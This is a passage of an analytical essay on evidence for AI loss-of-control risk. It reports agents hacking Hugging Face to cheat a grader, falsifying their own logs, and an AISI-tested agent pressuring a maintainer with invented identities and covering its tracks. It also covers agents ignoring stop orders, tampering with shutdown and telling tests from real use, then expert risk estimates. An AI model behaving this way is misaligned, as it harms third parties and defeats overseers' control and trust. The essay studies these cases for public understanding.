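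Models write out rough reasoning before they act. From this text, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the shared effort to cheat. At least one agent declined after judging the activity malicious. The text isn't always an accurate guide to why a model acts, so it's safer to rely on what the agents did.

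*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified parts of the records of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 cases, but every instance the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment meant to fool the automated grader.

The attack almost certainly happened, since the victim disclosed it, OpenAI admitted responsibility and outsiders examined the records. The explanation is less certain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the investigators say they can't rule out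 that it misled them. The other agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question.

The investigators also didn't study how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse if they had thought it useful. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to answer both questions, which could take weeks or months. One of the three investigators, speaking only for herself in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get.

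*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). By these measures the attack was a mild loss of control, because nobody was hurt and the activity against Hugging Face fell sharply as agents reached the end of their runs. Persistence is harder to judge inside OpenAI, whose systems remained compromised after 13 July.

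### Other incidents that summer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into systems at three organisations. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, says these were production systems, or ones in real use. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, adds that Meta then announced that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to servers through a flaw in another company's service. These admissions are fairly reliable, since a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product, but a company can make them only if it decides to look.

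Outsiders have found some cases the companies hadn't announced. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites like it. People believe the agents were OpenAI's, but this is weaker evidence than an admission from the company would be.

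AISI had its own incident a year after its researchers warned against reading too much into anecdotes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into practice networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most they could do. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

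In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

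AISI found no harm and stopped every run within an hour of its security alarm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester also found such behaviour, and that some of the attempts the two testers disclosed had succeeded.

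The models misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten in only 43 runs, a rate of about 21%, while GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35, or about 3%. The 19 actions were far from independent, because most belonged to a single long campaign by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The models also ran without the filters and with an open internet connection, which are not the conditions in which the public uses them.

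AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, also leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The answer affects whether we should call the agent ruthless or merely mistaken, but the maintainer would have had the same problem either way.

### Counting incidents in ordinary use

Most of these incidents began in tests, so they provide little evidence of what happens when people use AI at work. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, try to provide that evidence by collecting complaints from X. CLTR had recorded 1,664 incidents in 2026 as of late August, including 306 in July, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

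The method is clever but has obvious limits. For their first study, covering October 2025 to March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chat. One AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 0 to 9 on how convincingly they showed scheming or something related to it. The researchers counted posts scoring 5 or more as incidents and had 698 after removing duplicates.

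Of those, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning the behaviour looked misaligned or covert but the evidence was partial, the matter was minor or the post wasn't entirely credible. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. Two human experts scored a sample of 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was consistent, but both the experts and Claude could see only the posts.

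In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him for prejudice. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026) describes an Australian's assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner. The assistant apologised but couldn't put the stranger back.

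None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that many may be malfunctions. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the many times coding agents tried to put code into live use despite explicit orders not to, though an agent can also lose track of an order. We also can't calculate from this count how often agents go wrong, because we don't know how many millions of times people used them without trouble.

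July's apparent surge is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the first study had already found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If CLTR hasn't changed its method, July only returned to that level after a quiet June. News of the Hugging Face attack may also have encouraged people to post. CLTR thinks the total is too low, since an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and reports it on X, where most of the reports came from software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). The count shows that this behaviour happens outside laboratories, but it is much less useful for measuring how common it is.

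METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a stricter standard. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which involved some deception as well as overreach. The gap between 44 and 1,664 comes largely from the organisations' different criteria for what to count.

### How much human error explains

Many engineers blamed the summer's incidents on the people running the agents. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the attack on Hugging Face to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concludes that the companies' controls were inadequate. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents apart. AISI admits that it sometimes misconfigured its instructions, so that an agent wrongly concluded it could only succeed by going beyond its task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody monitored the runs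 live.

The misconfigured tasks explain much of this behaviour. An agent with an impossible task and an internet connection will try odd things, and a laboratory that gave it neither would have had fewer problems in July. This also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known precautions would have prevented the attack. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to succeed properly, and misconfigured tasks can't explain those runs.

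Human error is also a poor reason to stop worrying about AI, because humans will go on operating it. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems to carry out a test, but their mistakes were not evidence that the reactor was safe. If a government institute set up to uncover dangerous behaviour in AI can fail to anticipate it in its own tests, a company working to a deadline can too.

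The more hopeful reading is that people can correct such errors. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), Verma says that the laboratories quickly tightened security after the summer, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. AISI's staff, for example, discovered the agent through a general security alarm three days after the behaviour began.

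### Hacking on request

An obedient model can also do great damage if a criminal gives the orders. AISI tests how much of a simulated attack on a company's network a model can complete. The attack has 32 steps, from first entry to full control, and would take a human expert roughly two working days. In August 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 completed nearly ten with the same computing budget, and about 16 with a larger one.

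In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps per attempt. A skilled team could also have done it, but such teams are scarce and expensive, while anyone with access to a model can run many copies of it.

The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the model, which faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the result shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that it can cut off a country's electricity for weeks. That would mean getting past defenders who react and then keeping engineers from repairing the damage.

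Some evidence comes from real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords. Outside security specialists complained that the company had published too little for them to check its account. If the account is right, spies were handing most of an operation to AI months before any model finished AISI's course.

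### Help with biological weapons

Biology may be where AI could do the most harm, but the evidence there is mixed. On a written test of practical virology published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. Laboratory work requires more than answering difficult questions, which makes this result less frightening.

In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. It randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from that time. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

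Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, very small numbers on which to base national policy. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

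The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and no comparable trial has tested the models of 2026. It also provides little evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist with bad intentions, who already knows how to handle cells and might only need help with one difficult step.

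### How developers and scientists rate the danger

Developers' reports tend to combine low risk ratings with uncomfortable details. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. In April it rated that risk as very low for Mythos Preview too, but higher than for earlier models, even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is more capable, because people give it harder work and more access, so its rare lapses can do more damage.

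AI companies have based their ratings of biological risk more on caution than on proof. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied its stricter biological safeguards even though it had no definite evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. That was sensible, but people often quote such ratings as though the company had found a dangerous ability, when it may only have failed to rule one out.

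A company that rates its own product has a conflict of interest. Nobody died in the summer's incidents, so they are consistent with a low rating for catastrophic risk. But the ratings depend partly on the companies' ability to notice misbehaviour, and Anthropic found its three break-ins only after a rival's scandal prompted it to look. This makes the ratings less trustworthy, even if they turn out to be right.

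In February 2026, more than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries, led by Yoshua Bengio, published an international review of the science on AI safety. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so pre-release tests might miss dangerous abilities.

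The report came out before the summer's incidents, which make its warning look better founded but do not overturn its main finding. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days and broke into a real company, but none stayed out of human reach permanently. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asks whether the leading laboratories have now crossed the same capability threshold. Several developers did report similar behaviour within a few weeks of one another, but they had also all just started looking for it, which could explain the timing.

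### The film's claims and the evidence

This evidence supports some parts of *The Terminator* much better than others, and it gives the least support to the machine's inner life, which is what makes the film frightening. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what the agents did "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish without caring how, and it doesn't need to hate the person who made it. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight as it does in Hollywood, but "Gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase it borrows from Hemingway's description of going bankrupt.

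| Claim in the film | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes conscious | None that most scientists accept. Models can talk fluently about feelings, but they learned to do so from human writing | Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and none of the incidents needs it as an explanation |
| It hates or fears people | Agents have deceived and pressured real people, as AISI found | The agents were pursuing tasks. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans |
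| It fights with robots | Armies already use drones that can home in on a target without a pilot | All the incidents described here involved software alone |
| It changes overnight | Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours | The skills they used had improved over years, and IST expects a gradual start |
| It resists being switched off | Models tampered with shutdown programs in Palisade's tests, and an agent ignored orders to stop deleting emails | Clearer instructions stopped the tampering in some tests, AISI ended all its runs within an hour, and some agents in July gave up their own runs to help others |

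The last row matters most for policy and has the most evidence on both sides. Today's agents sometimes resist correction, but people have always stopped them eventually.

Whether people could stop a much more capable system is a separate question, and there are limits to what any test could tell us about it. One limit is that showing a disaster to be very unlikely takes a very large number of runs. If a laboratory runs an agent 1,000 times without a disaster, it can be fairly confident that the risk is below 0.3% per run. This is because, if the chance of disaster on each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. But if customers ran the agent a million times a day, a risk just under 0.3% would mean almost 3,000 disasters daily. To show that the risk is below one in a million, the laboratory would need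 about three million runs without a disaster.

Even that calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Claude Opus 4 apparently didn't in 2025, and a more capable model should be better at noticing small signs that a situation is artificial. Researchers also can't convincingly test what people most want to know, whether an AI could overpower its operators, because the test would have to give it a real chance to do so.

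These limits also apply to pessimistic conclusions. If some of today's misbehaviour comes from misunderstanding instructions, a more capable model might misbehave less. The fact that agents broke into a company to cheat on a test doesn't show that they would kill someone to pass it, and the investigators who read their records did not examine that question.

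## How far probability estimates can guide policy

No laboratory test can measure the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people estimate it, and in 2026 many of them put it at about 10%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" became a headline within days, in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him. In November, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quoted Aaron Scher of MIRI as saying that the median AI researcher saw something like a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all".

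*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same estimate from a survey of 241 models from 33 developers. The researchers warn that the models are probably repeating published polls of experts, so their agreement adds no evidence. Some people who quote 10% may also be repeating those polls.

### One number for several events

Scher was citing AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Scher mentioned only killing, although the survey question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment. It therefore included a future in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions.

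Other estimates cover much smaller disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts for a project at MIT. NDTV reports their result as a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI will cause more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A cyberattack that killed no one would count if it caused losses that large.

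*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, reports that the median expert sees a 10% chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI improves rapidly before 2030.

| Who gave about 10% | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Potentially ten years | None |
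| AI Impacts' median researcher | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

These people have mostly answered different questions, so a legislator who hears "10%" from several of them might wrongly think they have confirmed one another's findings.

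### What researchers told AI Impacts

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For one version of a question about AI risk, 1,321 of them estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

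AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, puts the new median at 10% and the mean at 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

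Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the result would be too high. For example, if the people who replied gave an average of 18.3% and everyone else would have given 5%, the average for the whole group would be about 6%. Grace and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond. But they could compare groups only by things they knew about everyone, such as where people worked, and not by how worried the people who didn't reply were.

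Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that asking people about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that came close to testing this. Asked to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. This shows that few researchers think of extinction first unless somebody brings it up. It is compatible with AI Impacts' results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud.

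AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked everyone about extremely bad outcomes in two ways, and that four differently worded questions produced similar medians in 2023 (three of 5% and one of 10%). This is a good answer to the charge that one odd phrase created the result, though all four questions raised the subject of extinction.

Researchers who accept a sizeable risk don't agree on what to do about it. When asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More of them had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes (83%), than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

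### Mean, median and the exact question

The two averages from 2023 can produce very different headlines. If five researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5%. The mean would be (0 + 1 + 5 + 15 + 60) ÷ 5 = 16.2%. Kestin and Soares quote the same two figures from the real survey. If the most worried researcher lowered her answer from 60% to 10%, the mean would fall to 6.2% and the median wouldn't change.

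The median better describes a typical researcher. But someone who has no idea which of the five is right might reasonably prefer the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the most worried researcher is correct alone adds 12 percentage points to the estimate. The choice also affects the trend. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled while the mean rose by only about an eighth, so a journalist could accurately report either that researchers' estimates had doubled or that they had barely moved.

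Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* used the median and, like Scher, left out disempowerment.

The wording of a question affects estimates even when it logically shouldn't. One version of the 2023 question asked about disasters caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that of the general question, even though the general question covered every disaster caused by AI advances, including these. Different researchers answered each version, so no one gave inconsistent answers. But naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, so Yudkowsky's warning about vivid details applies to experts too.

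Framing affected the estimates of timing even more. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

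Even forecasting specialists can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented 23% as experts' probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. It had asked them to estimate what share of their fellow panellists would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. After critics complained, it corrected the wording in both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

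### Experts against superforecasters

The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and specialists in various dangers. Participants made forecasts, argued for months and could earn money by persuading one another.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less, and hardly anyone in either group changed their mind.

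In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group were all experts on the subject, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. By the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

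Together they looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might bring their views closer. One of the best was whether a group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of their roughly 20-point gap. The summer's incidents might have shifted some of their views, but by their own estimate no single discovery would settle the argument.

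Much of the disagreement came from broader views about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and people to adapt to it, whereas the concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous without great care. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of very severe harm over that period, including a collapse in population or well-being, was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

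The institute now regularly surveys a panel that, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
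|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who quotes the 10% estimate without its condition is assuming that progress will be rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and ignores the possibilities between the two scenarios, would estimate about 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the public's median was 35%. If films had frightened the public into exaggerating AI's dangers, we'd expect the public to give the highest estimate.

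### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must be able to explain why it is restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so by citing a probability estimate nobody can justify. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify one.

Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, which is what statisticians call a set of comparable cases used to estimate a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, but the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other animals provide very little evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.

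A reliable theory can also support a probability estimate. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. There is no accepted theory of this kind for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments do.

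The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record proves little about rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never reports a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that she is worse. If her minimum is *ε*, she errs on only a fraction *ε* of events and loses about *ε* on each, so her average loss is about *ε*². Luck affects every score far more than that, and the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/*ε*⁴.

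The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them equally whenever they agree, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough. So researchers could learn something about who forecasts rare events well, although success with floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

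Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and worries about AI are common among people who take up forecasting. The scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong suffers an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% instead of one in a million loses almost nothing. Policymakers may then misread the estimates. Lina Khan, for example, once described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

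### What happens without a number

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. Such checks work for forecasts of progress but not of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, and they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

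Governments already rely on expert judgement when records are thin. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy asked ten earth scientists how likely a volcano was to break through a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their combined estimate was about one in 70 million per year. The scientists had old lava flows to study, which is more evidence than anyone has for superintelligence. They still disagreed, and the department used their combined estimate anyway.

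Policymakers who refuse to give a number still have to judge the probability. A government that spends nothing on a danger is treating its probability as too low to justify the cost, even if no official states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, they can't be confident of that either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is small.

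In November 2026 a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors said 60–80%, others said the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give an estimate. The last answer is honest, but a minister must still vote for or against a bill.

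Even low estimates can have large implications. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 per year. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, and such damage can happen without killing anyone, as at Three Mile Island. If the superforecasters are right, AI poses a risk that regulators would not tolerate from a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even 0.38% may be far too high, and nobody can prove them wrong.

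They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Incident reporting qualifies because it costs little and would improve later estimates. A ban on superintelligence and a promise never to restrict training don't qualify. In their view, the Frontier Act's cost-benefit test would be hard to apply because it depends on a probability nobody knows.

### Whether technical knowledge settles it

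Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind. This is closer to the opposite of what critics should expect if, as they say, the fear comes from ignorance. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

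Field's survey shows that people can be good at machine learning without having considered the case for catastrophic risk, so a technical reputation alone doesn't make someone an authority on the risk. The survey doesn't show that learning the arguments for that risk makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to read about them. LeCun knows the coffee robot argument well and still rejects it.

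Field also found that experts fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people can't control. Leading researchers are just as divided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from LeCun, about 50% from Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Yudkowsky.

Some of that spread comes from definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that p(doom) has no fixed meaning and no standard method of calculation. In 2023, Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second figure includes disasters in which AI never disobeys anyone. Hinton has said that his estimate is above 50%, but that he quotes a lower one out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

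In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He gave no number, so his statement is vaguer than 46%, but it makes clear what he fears and when it could happen.

Views also seem to vary with where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. The laboratory staff may know things that outsiders don't, or they may have joined because they already expected such growth, and we can't tell which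 from the interviews.

Forecasting extinction also takes knowledge that few AI researchers have. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, argues that making a deadly virus involves so many delicate steps that an AI's attempt would probably fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the predictions are too vague for anyone to disprove. Her objection is fair when people give a percentage without explaining how the disaster would happen, but it is weaker against claims that researchers can test in a laboratory, such as whether a model will tamper with its off switch.

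### Being wrong about progress

Both experts and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys have also kept moving their predictions to earlier dates. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 they had moved that date to 2042.

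People who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics competitions may not have underestimated its danger. Danger depends not only on a system's ability but also on whether developers can give it the right goals, whether operators can stop it, and whether defenders use the same advances to protect themselves.

Both groups among the institute's 22 debaters, for example, gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100, but their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100. Faster progress than the sceptics expected therefore wouldn't remove most of the gap. Superforecasters also don't always expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour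 software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date.

Discovering mistakes about progress should still change the estimates somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The person who gave rapid progress one chance in four, and so arrived at 4%, should raise her estimate to about 8% if recent results persuade her that the chance is three in four. New models can show whether she was right to raise the chance of rapid progress, but not whether the experts' 2% and 10%, which she used to calculate both estimates, were sound.

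## What it costs to regulate too early or too late

A legislator could read all these estimates and still not know whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or almost nothing. If she backs a strict law and the danger turns out to be imaginary, people lose some of the medicines and wealth that AI would have brought them. If she waits and the danger is real, the loss could be far larger and may be permanent.

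### Precaution and its critics

Governments have faced this choice before, over chemicals, nuclear power and the climate. Under a precautionary approach, they restrict an activity that might do serious harm before there is proof that it does. Under cost-benefit analysis, they estimate a rule's cost and the harm it would probably prevent, and adopt it only if the harm prevented outweighs the cost.

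Cass Sunstein, who helped to explain how fears spread, is also the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version, expressed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. He objects to the strong version, which calls for regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the rule is expensive. He argues that, taken literally, the strong version forbids everything, including doing nothing. For example, a government that keeps a new drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease.

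The money spent on complying with regulation may itself lead to deaths, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein discusses a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. By the most pessimistic estimate he cites, every $7 million spent on compliance leads to one death. At that rate, the limit could have killed nearly 30 people a year. He admits that researchers dispute these estimates.

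The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that some choices don't have comparable risks on both sides. Saving energy, for example, would avoid some offshore oil drilling without creating appreciable danger. This point is fair and applies to AI too. Making a company report accidents is more like saving energy, while banning the training of larger models is more like withholding the drug.

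Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends special precautions against worst cases because people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can say how likely the disaster is.

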